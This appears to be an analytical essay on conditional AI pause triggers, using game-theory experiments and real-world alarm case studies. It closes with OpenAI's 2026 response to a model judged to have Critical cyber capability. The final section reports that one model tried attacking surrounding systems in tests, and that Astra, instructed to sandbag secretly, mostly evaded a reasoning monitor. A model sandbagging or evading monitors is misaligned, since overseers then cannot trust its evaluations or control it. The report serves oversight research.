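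Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but specified none of these. The conditions for lifting a pause matter because a company that can't tell how long a pause will last can't estimate what it will cost, and it has more reason to refuse if it suspects the pause will be permanent.

Anthropic's willingness to pause if its rivals verifiably do gives them some evidence of its intentions, but if every developer promised only that, they could all keep the promise without ever pausing. For a pause to begin, one developer has to stop first, or an outside event has to prompt them all to stop together. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, Anthropic said it would "take actions" towards a credible pause without being more specific, and OpenAI had argued for a different approach the day before.

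The trade publication Techzine called the proposal "completely untenable" because no one can entirely prevent a laboratory from developing new models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek could ignore a plea from Washington. Anthropic had partly conceded this when it warned that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and made its own pause depend on systems for checking that others had stopped. The parties to a pause therefore need to be able to see whether the others have stopped, as well as whether the trigger has been met.

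### Experiments with known and uncertain thresholds

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how people behave when they know exactly where a danger begins and when they don't. They put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy poker chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost about €15 in a "catastrophe".

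Half the groups knew they needed 150 chips, while the others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200 and that a spinning wheel would pick it after they bought their chips. Before buying, each player proposed a group total and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. Within each half, some groups faced an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20, but this uncertainty made no significant difference.

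Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 reached it. The other two failed because one person in each bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. None of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold reached it. Sixteen of them bought too few chips to have any chance, and the other four had at most a 20% chance. On average, groups bought more than 150 chips when they knew the threshold and fewer than 80 when they didn't.

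The reason is the price of the chips. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each. The tenth saves €6 by buying none, but loses €15 in the catastrophe and another 75 cents because the group has fewer chips. Each player therefore gains by contributing as long as the others do, as in the pause game. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and also pays the buyer 5 cents. An expensive chip costs €1, so nobody gains by buying one, even though it is worth €2 to the ten players together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all contributed but each does better by holding back.

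Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the level of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. They ran ten groups of ten players at each of five levels. If the tipping point could lie anywhere in a range ten chips wide, one more chip reduces the risk by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer, which is more than it costs. If the range is twenty chips wide, the chip is worth 80 cents, which is less than it costs. The break-even width is just under 16 chips.

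| Chips needed | Groups that were certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escape. The results in the first and last rows match those of 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and are not a replication. Between the second and third rows, widening the range by five chips at each end was enough to make groups stop protecting themselves. People also became less honest about their intentions when the threshold was unclear, using pledges to get others to pay rather than to tell each other what they would do.

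People may also learn about the threshold late. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a ten-round game played by 240 people in Australia, in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of what they had left if their group paid too little into a shared fund. When players knew that the threshold was $120, nine groups out of ten paid that much. When it could be anything up to $240, three out of ten did. Some groups received an unexpected warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Four out of ten reached $120 after a warning that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and seven out of ten did after a warning that it was between $108 and $132.

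With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could be chance, although the narrower warning clearly increased what people paid in the second half. Even then, only two of those ten groups paid the $132 ($22 per person) that would have made them safe.

Nobody can say to within 10% how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it. If developers behave like these students, fear of a danger that begins at an unknown level of capability will not be enough to make them cooperate.

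### How a chosen trigger differs from a natural threshold

Negotiators could instead choose an exact number, such as a limit on the computing used to train a model. That limit would be as precise as 150 poker chips, but it may not produce the same cooperation, because in the experiments a loss followed automatically when a group fell short. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the location of a natural threshold is known, "nature herself enforces an agreement". A developer that exceeds an agreed computing limit faces no consequences unless other people impose them.

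At the 2009 climate talks, governments adopted an exact goal of keeping warming below 2°C, but Barrett and Dannenberg note that the cuts countries then pledged were virtually certain to miss it. They suspect that negotiators wanted the number to come from science because nobody would have believed in a threshold set by politics, but scientists could not locate the danger that precisely.

Their uncertain groups also had an obvious number to choose. Buying 200 chips would have removed all risk, and about a third of the players proposed exactly that. It didn't help, because a player who bought one chip fewer still saved €1 and gave up only 20 cents. A fine of a little over 80 cents for each missing chip would have made the target stable. The treaty that protects the ozone layer similarly restricts trade with countries outside it. Scholefield and colleagues describe comparable ideas for AI, including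 trade restrictions on AI products between states that meet safety standards and those that don't, and a plan for computing companies to refuse service to unlicensed developers.

An agreed trigger needs less enforcement if developers are in an assurance game, where each would stop if it were confident that the others would too. Drivers similarly keep to one side of the road mostly because they expect others to, not because they fear the police. If each developer does better by continuing whatever the others do, the trigger also needs a penalty for ignoring it. The experiments can't show which situation AI developers are in. They also tested whether people would pay to avoid a danger, which is not quite the same as stopping work when a trigger is reached.

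The advantage of a chosen trigger is that people can set it anywhere, including well before the point where they think the danger begins.

### Arguments about whether the condition holds

Someone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism can reply that a trigger only changes what people argue about. A developer that wants to continue can deny that its model has met the condition, without having to deny that the model is dangerous.

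Test results can be disputed. Karnofsky points out that a model may do well on a test because it has memorised similar problems, and that a model that does badly might do better with different prompts or more tools. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's similar point that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is very different from helping someone make a weapon.

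An argument over whether a model scored above 80% is at least narrower than one over whether it is "dangerous", because people can settle only the first by rerunning a test. Negotiators could narrow the condition further by counting the operations used in training, which would leave little to argue about. But the conditions that are easiest to check tend to be the ones people care least about. The operation count is a rough guide to danger, and it gets worse as better methods let developers do more with the same computing.

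Righetti proposes starting from a result that would persuade policymakers and the public that a pause was justified, then designing a practical test that could produce it. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and even a safe version would need careful design, but its result would be much easier to interpret than a quiz score.

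Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues also review, would instead make developers provide "affirmative evidence of safety". When a regulator has to prove danger, a developer can keep working while experts disagree, but under this rule their disagreement would keep the model on hold. The rule would do more than any improvement in testing to stop disputes from disabling a trigger, but for that reason developers are less likely to accept it. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that current tests can't certify a system as safe, so a strict version of the rule might amount to a ban.

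The leading AI companies would not tolerate many false alarms if each one stopped them for six months. One way to address this is to make the first response small. Under the conditional treaty, a large training run triggers an inspection, which a developer can accept even if the model turns out to be harmless. Whether a pause follows depends on what the inspectors find.

### Rival triggers

People who want a trigger disagree on which one to use. The proposed treaties that Scholefield and colleagues compare would start regulating models at very different amounts of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps.

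| Proposal | Threshold in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ |
| Tolga Bilge | 10²³ |
| Robert Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ |

The highest of these thresholds is ten thousand times the lowest. OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, which would have put it over two of them and under the other two. Other people want a different kind of trigger. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao were among the scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 and asked for red lines in AI development. When there are several triggers, a developer can point to one that it hasn't reached.

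Schelling's work offers some hope, because people who would all rather have some trigger than none only need to find one that stands out, not the best one. 10²⁵ is a round number, and the European Union's AI Act already uses it to identify the general-purpose models it treats as posing systemic risk. Its use in the Act can make the number stand out even to people the Act doesn't bind. PauseAI uses the same figure.

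But companies care where a trigger is set, whereas drivers don't much mind which side of the road everyone agrees to use. A low threshold would hold back far more companies than a high one, and each company would like the threshold set just above its own plans. The parties have to bargain, and they may fail to agree even though all would gain from an agreement.

They could also adopt several triggers at once, with a stronger response at each. Bilge's treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. People who disagree about where danger begins would each get part of what they want, though they would still have to agree on the numbers.

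Better training methods will also make any fixed number outdated. Miotti and Wasil want governments to review theirs at least once a year in Geneva, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest a review as often as every couple of months. Each revision keeps the number relevant but reopens the bargaining. Revisions also make the trigger less like a convention, because people have to keep checking which number is in force.

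### Triggers as a reason to wait

An agreed trigger could give people a respectable excuse to do nothing until it goes off. Yudkowsky criticized people for waiting for a sign that nobody had specified. A developer waiting for an agreed trigger might feel even more comfortable doing nothing, since it could say it was keeping to the agreement.

The poker-chip experiments give some support to this worry. Groups that knew they needed 150 chips bought about 151 on average when the loss was also certain, and about 156 when the loss was uncertain. It made sense for them to do just enough, because 150 was enough. Developers who did just enough to stay below a chosen number would be safe only if whoever chose it had guessed correctly.

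*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises the related problem that people get used to things that would once have alarmed them. One condition on its imagined list from 2020 is that AI shows what looks like deception or pretends to share its developers' aims, which it has since done. Anyone writing such a list in hindsight can include things that have already happened, which weakens the example. But it still suggests why people should write their conditions down early, because without a written promise from 2020, nobody can show that a company has broken one.

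A trigger can also make people start work sooner. Karnofsky argues that a company which has promised certain safeguards by the time its models reach a tripwire has to estimate when that will be and hire people in time. Anthropic reported doing this, and its security teams and several others had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready. This resembles the schedule of tasks and start dates that Yudkowsky complained nobody had drawn up. A trigger has this effect only if the promised action takes preparation, because a company that has promised simply to stop need not prepare before its models reach the tripwire.

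The harm from waiting depends on where people put the trigger. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the length of task AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 80 hours, and the necessary safeguards take a year to build. At that rate, the task length would double three times in the year, so the trigger has to be at 10 hours. If negotiators chose 40 hours, which sounds cautious because it is half the dangerous level, they would have only four months to build the safeguards.

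A pause that began at 40 hours could make up the lost time, but only if developers could already check that their rivals had stopped. Anthropic gives the lack of a system for checking this as a reason for not promising more now. The parties would therefore have to build the inspection system before the trigger was met, and their agreement could set separate deadlines for that work.

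## Why an agreed trigger can be met and not acted on

Some developers may carry on after a trigger is met, even if they have all agreed on an exact condition, an inspector has announced that a model meets it, and each can see whether the others have stopped. Each then knows what it promised to do and knows that the others know. This common knowledge helps a developer that wants to stop but is afraid of stopping alone, but it doesn't stop one that would rather continue whatever the others do.

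### When continuing pays more

In the original pause game, a developer that continues while all the others pause gets 3, which is less than the 4 it gets by joining them. But a long lead over every rival could be worth more than 4. Suppose it is worth 5.

| | All the others pause | At least one other continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 4 | 0 |
| **Continue** | 5 | 2 |

A developer now does better by continuing in both columns. If *q* is the chance that all the others will pause, pausing is worth 4*q* on average and continuing is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*. Pausing is at least as good only if *q* is 2 or more, which is impossible for a probability. So every developer continues and gets 2, although each would get 4 if they all paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if an announcement raises *q* to 1, continuing is worth 5 and pausing only 4.

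A penalty *f* for continuing can change the result. Continuing is then worth 2 + 3*q* − *f*, and pausing is at least as good when *q* is 2 − *f* or more. With a penalty just above 1, a developer will pause if it is almost certain that the others will. With a penalty of 1.33, it needs a two-thirds chance that they will, as in the original game. With a penalty above 2, it does best to pause whatever the others do. A penalty between 1 and 2 therefore turns the dilemma back into a game in which common knowledge is useful, but it doesn't replace that knowledge.

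Deterrence depends on the penalty a developer expects. If a developer thinks regulators would catch it half the time and back down in half of those cases, the expected penalty is only a quarter of the official one.

Rivals can also punish each other without a regulator if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose that once anyone breaks a pause, nobody ever pauses again. A developer that breaks the pause gains 1 immediately (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). The later losses are enough to deter it if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. But a developer that expects its lead to be decisive doesn't expect any later rounds, so this deterrent is weakest when AI is close to the point people fear most.

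Developers may also value a lead differently. Suppose one thinks the danger is slight and values a lead at 5 in its table, while its four rivals value it at 3. If the rivals know this, they expect it to continue, so they continue too. In this case, better information about each other makes a pause less likely. A penalty that changed only that developer's behaviour would make a pause possible again for all five.

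### Promises that stop being attractive

A penalty works only if somebody is willing to impose it when the time comes. The economics paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why even a sensible government might not be. In its example, the government would prefer that nobody lived on a certain flood plain. It could say that it will never build dams or levees there, and people who believed this would build elsewhere. But people realise that once the houses exist, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build on the plain, and army engineers later put up the levees.

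Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. It is the best plan when the government makes it, but not when it has to be carried out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Refusing to build levees was meant to influence where people built their houses. Once the houses are built, refusing can no longer do that and only leaves them to flood.

The same thing could happen to a pause trigger. Suppose a government says it will halt any developer whose model reaches a certain capability without proper safeguards. Safeguards would cost the developer 1 unit and a halt would cost it 5, so it will build them if it thinks the government is more than 20% likely to impose the halt. Suppose it doesn't build them and its model reaches the capability. A halt would do the country 10 units of harm through lost business and lost ground to foreign rivals, and the government expects only 8 from letting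 the developer continue, so the government doesn't impose the halt. The developer skipped the safeguards because it expected this. If the government had been unable to make exceptions, the developer would have built the safeguards and no halt would have been needed.

A developer's own promise can have the same flaw. A company may win the trust of employees, customers and regulators as soon as it promises to pause. By the time its model reaches the threshold, it has already had much of that benefit, while nearly all the losses from pausing are still ahead. It may also expect to lose only a little trust by breaking its promise if it can offer a respectable reason.

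Kydland and Prescott, who did not blame the problem on policymakers being "stupid or evil", recommended rules simple enough that everyone would notice a departure from them, and institutions that made the rules slow to change. For example, Congress could pass rules for taxes and the money supply that took effect only two years later. They allowed faster changes in emergencies. That exception is a problem for a pause trigger, because the day a model meets the condition will look like an emergency to everyone involved. One answer would be to let the parties tighten a trigger at once but loosen it only after a long delay.

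The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that bind a government to the same action in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", from rules that set different responses to different circumstances in advance. A pause trigger is the second, more flexible kind, which makes it easier to accept than a permanent ban.

### Waivers, rewrites and denials

People who write rules can't foresee everything, so they often allow exceptions for unusual circumstances. Even a small chance that a developer will use such an exception can undo a joint pause. Take the original pause game with five developers, and suppose each has an independent 10% chance of deciding that its own circumstances are exceptional. The chance that all four of a developer's rivals will pause is then 0.9 to the fourth power, or 0.656, just under the two-thirds that the developer needs in order to pause.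 All five therefore continue, though each would have been glad to pause with the rest. An outside body that could grant a waiver only to everyone at once would avoid this, because no developer would have to fear pausing alone.

A company can avoid an embarrassing waiver by changing the rule before its model reaches the threshold. Some changes are honest, as when a company drops a test that turned out to measure the wrong thing. But a company can say the old threshold was too low either because it has learned something or because it wants to avoid the pause, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The timing is some evidence, since a revision is more believable a year before a model is due to reach the threshold than a month before.

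A developer can also deny that its model meets the condition, most easily if it does the measuring itself. It can choose a weak version of the test, put the test off, or interpret a borderline result in its own favour. This may not be dishonest, because people who have spent a year on a model will find good reasons to doubt a result that would stop them from using it.

### Why it helps to write the rule early

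These obstacles come from self-interest, whereas Yudkowsky was mostly concerned with embarrassment. A rule written in advance deals much better with embarrassment, as Grace noted about fire procedures. Someone drafting a rule about models that may exist in two years is not criticising a colleague's work or admitting to being frightened today. Companies also have less reason to bend the rule in their own favour when nobody yet knows whose model will meet the condition first.

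The rule also changes who has to explain themselves when the trigger is met. Without a rule, training continues by default, and an employee who wants to halt a run has to persuade everyone else. Under a rule that requires a halt, anyone who wants to continue has to request an exception and sign their name to it, so the fear of looking bad favours pausing.

The drawback of an early rule is that people find it easy to promise something distant, because they don't yet feel what they would have to give up, and some will have changed jobs before anyone has to pause. An early rule can therefore be enough when pausing means giving up little and people mainly fear looking foolish, but it also needs a penalty when pausing means giving up a lot. Public alarms outside AI include examples of both situations.

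### The Covid emergency

On 30 January 2020 the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the new coronavirus a public health emergency of international concern, WHO's highest level of alert. An outbreak may qualify if it meets at least two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it poses a significant risk of international spread, and it poses a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. The Director-General decides after hearing from a committee of experts.

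The committee had been divided when it first met a week earlier. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020) lists 7,711 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries by 30 January. The committee believed countries could still stop the virus with strong measures to find and isolate cases.

Most governments did not begin a comprehensive response when WHO raised its official alarm over the coronavirus in January 2020. *COVID-19* (2021), a review of the global response by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, called February 2020 "a lost month". Many governments took concerted action only after WHO started calling the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, when there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. The regulations behind the January alarm don't define or even use the word "pandemic", so a word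 with no agreed consequences may have moved governments more than the official alarm did. But hospitals in some countries were also filling up by then, which may have mattered more than either.

The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the committee's disagreement delayed the alarm by about eight days. Governments then lost roughly six more weeks. The panel said that many did not grasp the threat or know what to do about it, and that waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while they were unsure how serious the disease was.

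The alarm did little to change that calculation. WHO told all countries to be ready to detect and isolate cases, but it could not penalise those that weren't. It also advised against restricting travel and trade. A country that significantly interfered with international traffic had to send WHO its reasons within 48 hours, while a country that did too little had no similar duty. A pause trigger should instead require reasons from those who don't act.

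Misleading early evidence also made waiting easier to defend. Countries at first tested only people with symptoms who had recently been to Wuhan, so they could hardly have found local cases. Partly as a result, most of the cases found outside China were in people who had travelled there, which suggested that the virus was not spreading locally.

Some governments and organisations did move quickly. The 2003 SARS epidemic had led governments in East and South-East Asia to set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak, and the countries that recognised the threat early did much better than those that waited. CEPI, a fund created in 2017 to pay for vaccines against epidemic diseases, was backing its first candidates by 20 January, ten days before the alarm. Still, the panel found that formal preparedness scores had not predicted how well countries coped.

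### The famine in Somalia

The United Nations declares a famine when conditions in an area pass a set of numerical thresholds. CARE International's *The mathematics of crisis* gives two of them: more than 30% of people acutely malnourished, and more than two deaths a day for every 10,000 people. In a town of 10,000, the second means about 60 deaths a month, so a declaration based on these figures has to come after many people have died.

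Analysts issued warnings for 11 months before the UN declared famine in southern Somalia in 2011, according to *When early warning is not enough* (2012) by FEWS NET, a famine-warning network funded by the American government. In March 2011, they warned specifically of famine. The UN made its first declaration, for two regions, on 20 July.

Many people had died by the time famine was declared. *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013) estimates that the emergency caused about 258,000 deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, more than half of them among children under five. Other assumptions about the normal death rate gave totals as low as 143,000. Deaths were already rising in October 2010, and from May 2011 the emergency was causing more than 20,000 a month. Global Issues' *Another Somalian Famine* (2017) puts the number who died before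 the declaration at about 120,000, which can only be a rough figure. *Facing famine* also concludes that deaths had probably peaked by the time of the declaration.

The declaration did get people to act. DFAT's *The Australian response*, an evaluation for the Australian government, found that Australia and the vast majority of other donors gave on a large scale once the UN had declared famine. Australia had given $3 million to a UN fund for Somalia that March, after its officials in Nairobi and Canberra noticed conditions worsening. Aid increased substantially in September and October, according to ReliefWeb's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity*. Donors already had the evidence, and the declaration seems to have made it acceptable to spend a lot of money in response, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a fire alarm.

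The prospect of a famine declaration may also have encouraged people to wait. CARE International complains that aid agencies sometimes have to wait for a declaration to get funds that would have done more good earlier, and that the lack of one becomes an excuse for doing nothing. Philippe Lazzarini, who coordinated the UN's humanitarian work in Somalia, admitted that "we could have done more before famine was declared" (UN News, 2013).

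Some obstacles would have remained even with a better threshold. Donors struggled to act on warnings that gave only probabilities, according to *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*. There was also a war, American anti-terrorism law kept aid out of the south, and al-Shabaab, the armed group that controlled much of the area, restricted aid agencies. Someone who had decided to help in March might still have been unable to reach the people in need.

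### The flood scheme in Bangladesh

In Bangladesh, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, worked with the Red Cross and Red Crescent and several other UN agencies on a plan to act before severe flooding along the Jamuna river caused harm. OCHA's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020) describes two triggers, both based on forecasts.

- Agencies would get ready if a ten-day forecast gave a more than 50% chance that the river's flow at the Bahadurabad gauging station would pass 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days, which happens about once in five years.
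- They would hand out aid if a five-day forecast had the water there rising 0.85 metres above the government's official danger level.

A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society checked the forecasts twice a day. Once the team confirmed that a forecast had passed a trigger, it would tell the agencies by email and in a WhatsApp group. The senior UN official in the country could call a coordination meeting, but the agencies could start work without waiting for it. The UN's emergency fund had set aside $5.34 million, divided it among the agencies and approved the letters releasing it. The plan also covered how the money would be spent, including $53 for each of 61,500 poor households, sent to their mobile phones.

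The UN's emergency relief coordinator approved the plan on 26 June 2020. On 4 July the ten-day forecast passed the first trigger, the Centre for Humanitarian Data reports, and the UN's emergency fund, CERF, released $5.2 million. Agencies had authority to spend the money within four hours, according to CERF, which called this the fastest allocation in its history. The second forecast passed its trigger less than a week later, and aid workers began distributing cash and supplies. About 220,000 people received help within five days, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*, while the Centre for Humanitarian Data gives a total of 200,000.

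The forecasts were far from perfect. OCHA's partners looked at past floods and found that both triggers would have gone off about 40% of the time, only the first 30% of the time, and only the second the rest of the time. The scheme could tolerate this because the first trigger paid only for preparations, and the second would release the money even if the first had not gone off. WHO's committee, by contrast, had to choose between a full emergency and none, and in January 2020 it asked WHO to consider adding a level in between.

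The scheme has also worked more than once. According to WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation Bangladesh, July 2024* (2024), the agencies acted four days before a flood in the same river basin in July 2024 and reached more people than anyone had previously reached ahead of a fast-moving disaster.

### The red line in Syria

On 20 August 2012 President Barack Obama told reporters that the United States' red line in Syria's civil war would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said this would change his calculus but did not say what he would do. Neither Congress nor America's allies had agreed to the red line.

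In April 2013 the White House said that American intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. In June it said the agencies were now highly confident, and that 100 to 150 people had died. Obama promised more support to the Syrian opposition but did not order a strike. Because his wording had been vague, he could reasonably say that small attacks were not "a whole bunch".

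On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin hit the suburbs of Damascus. The American government put the number of dead at 1,429 and blamed the Syrian government. The British parliament voted against joining a military response, and on 31 August Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval. A few days later he said at a press conference, "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line." He was referring to the international ban on chemical weapons, but the remark made it less clear who had promised to do what.

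Neither chamber of Congress held a final vote on a strike. On 14 September Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and by June 2014 Syria had handed over all of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. The threat of a strike probably helped to produce the agreement, and a strike might have destroyed far fewer weapons, so the red line was not a complete failure. But Syria had not given up everything. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens of people, and President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base within three days, without asking Congress. The two presidents could respond so differently because the response had always been up to whoever held the office.

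### What separated the alarms

| Alarm | What set it off | Response fixed beforehand | Who still had to decide | Time until large-scale action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | Broad criteria, applied by experts | None that bound governments | Every government | About six weeks in many countries |
| Somalia | Measured hunger and deaths | None | Every donor | Six weeks or more, after 11 months of warnings |
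| Bangladesh | Forecasts of flow and water level | Amounts, recipients and tasks | Nobody | Hours for the money, days for the aid |
| Syria | Large-scale movement or use of chemical weapons | None | The president, who then asked Congress | No strike, but a disarmament deal after 24 days |

Only the flood scheme let people act without deciding again whether to act. In the other three, people had to make new decisions after the alarm, and they still had all the same reasons to hesitate. CEPI's early start on vaccines fits this pattern because CEPI already had money and a mandate to spend it on this kind of disease.

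The choice of condition also mattered. A famine threshold that counts deaths is met only after people have died, whereas a flood forecast comes before the flood. A trigger for an AI pause could have the same flaw if its condition were an accident of a certain size. The Somali donors could have tied some of their money to the March warning, which was earlier but less certain.

But the Bangladesh scheme was also by far the easiest to carry out. It cost about $5 million, and $53 is useful to a poor household even if the flood never comes. The agencies wanted to spend the money, so the plan only had to remove delays. Nobody had to give up something they wanted to keep, as a developer would in a pause. The scheme shows that people can respond within hours when they have settled everything in advance, but it doesn't show that planning can make a reluctant party comply.

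The red line resembles a pause more closely, because acting on it would have been dangerous and expensive, the public opposed doing so, and the person who had drawn the line could reconsider. An advance agreement to pause would have to take the decision away from the people who most want to continue. For example, developers could sign contracts that require the companies that rent them computing power to suspend a training run once an inspector certifies that a model has met the condition. The developer could still go to court, but the run would stay stopped in the meantime.

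Four cases can't prove that advance arrangements caused the different outcomes. The cases are well known partly because they went so well or so badly, and they differ in many other ways, including how burdensome it was to act, how many people had to agree, and whether there was a war. Nobody knows what governments would have done in February 2020 without WHO's alarm, or whether Syria would have given up any weapons without Obama's red line. Experience may also explain the outcomes, since Bangladesh floods every year and the Asian countries that moved quickly against Covid had been through SARS.

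It would be fairer to study every alarm of one kind, whether or not anyone remembers it. Covid was the sixth international health emergency WHO had declared since 2009, and researchers could compare what governments did in the weeks after each one. They could also collect all the schemes that release money on a forecast, including any that failed to pay out when a river flooded. But most of these alarms are meant for people who gain little by ignoring them, so even a complete record would be weak evidence about what a company would do if it expected to profit from carrying on.

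## What AI developers did when their own thresholds were reached

Company safety frameworks, which are published sets of if-then commitments, test pause triggers in a way that flood relief cannot, because a developer that stops work loses time to its rivals. In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide what to do about Astra, a model that might have reached the highest level in OpenAI's framework. Anthropic had faced a similar decision in 2025, and in February 2026 it gave up an earlier promise to pause.

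### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A High model makes a known route to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model opens a route that did not exist before, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

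OpenAI classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards strict enough for a Critical model.

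OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached a threshold. A Safety Advisory Group of its senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders accept or reject it, overseen by a board committee. The group weighs all the evidence together, so no test score automatically decides the outcome. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still addressing the risk.

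### From "cannot rule out" to release

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing it.

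OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller runs continued, but its largest planned run and many Astra workloads were still paused. OpenAI said the new security work had caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

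The monitoring system can also trigger a pause, but only of a single activity. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they haven't confirmed a breach.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

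The evidence for the finding was strong but mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts gave the model a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, but no hints. Astra found previously unknown flaws and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke an operating system's protections within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

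The company could have used that result to deny reaching the threshold, because the framework's first condition requires attacks on "many" hardened systems and OpenAI's own experts had described two. It declared the threshold met anyway, which is evidence against the view that a developer will always deny reaching its own trigger. But by then the declaration no longer stopped anything, because the large run had restarted four days earlier and OpenAI had already built the safeguards it considered sufficient. A company gives up much less by admitting that it has reached a threshold when it is ready to continue.

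The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But when researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without being caught, a monitor that read its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly, and a capability threshold is of little use if a model can hide the capability. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that it would do the same unprompted.

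### Whether the framework required a halt

The campaign group ControlAI has said that OpenAI's framework required it to halt. The wording gives this reading considerable support. The instruction to "halt further development" has no exception for work done under improved security, and OpenAI was still defining stricter requirements in the weeks after 7 August. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It was only beginning the rewrite on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

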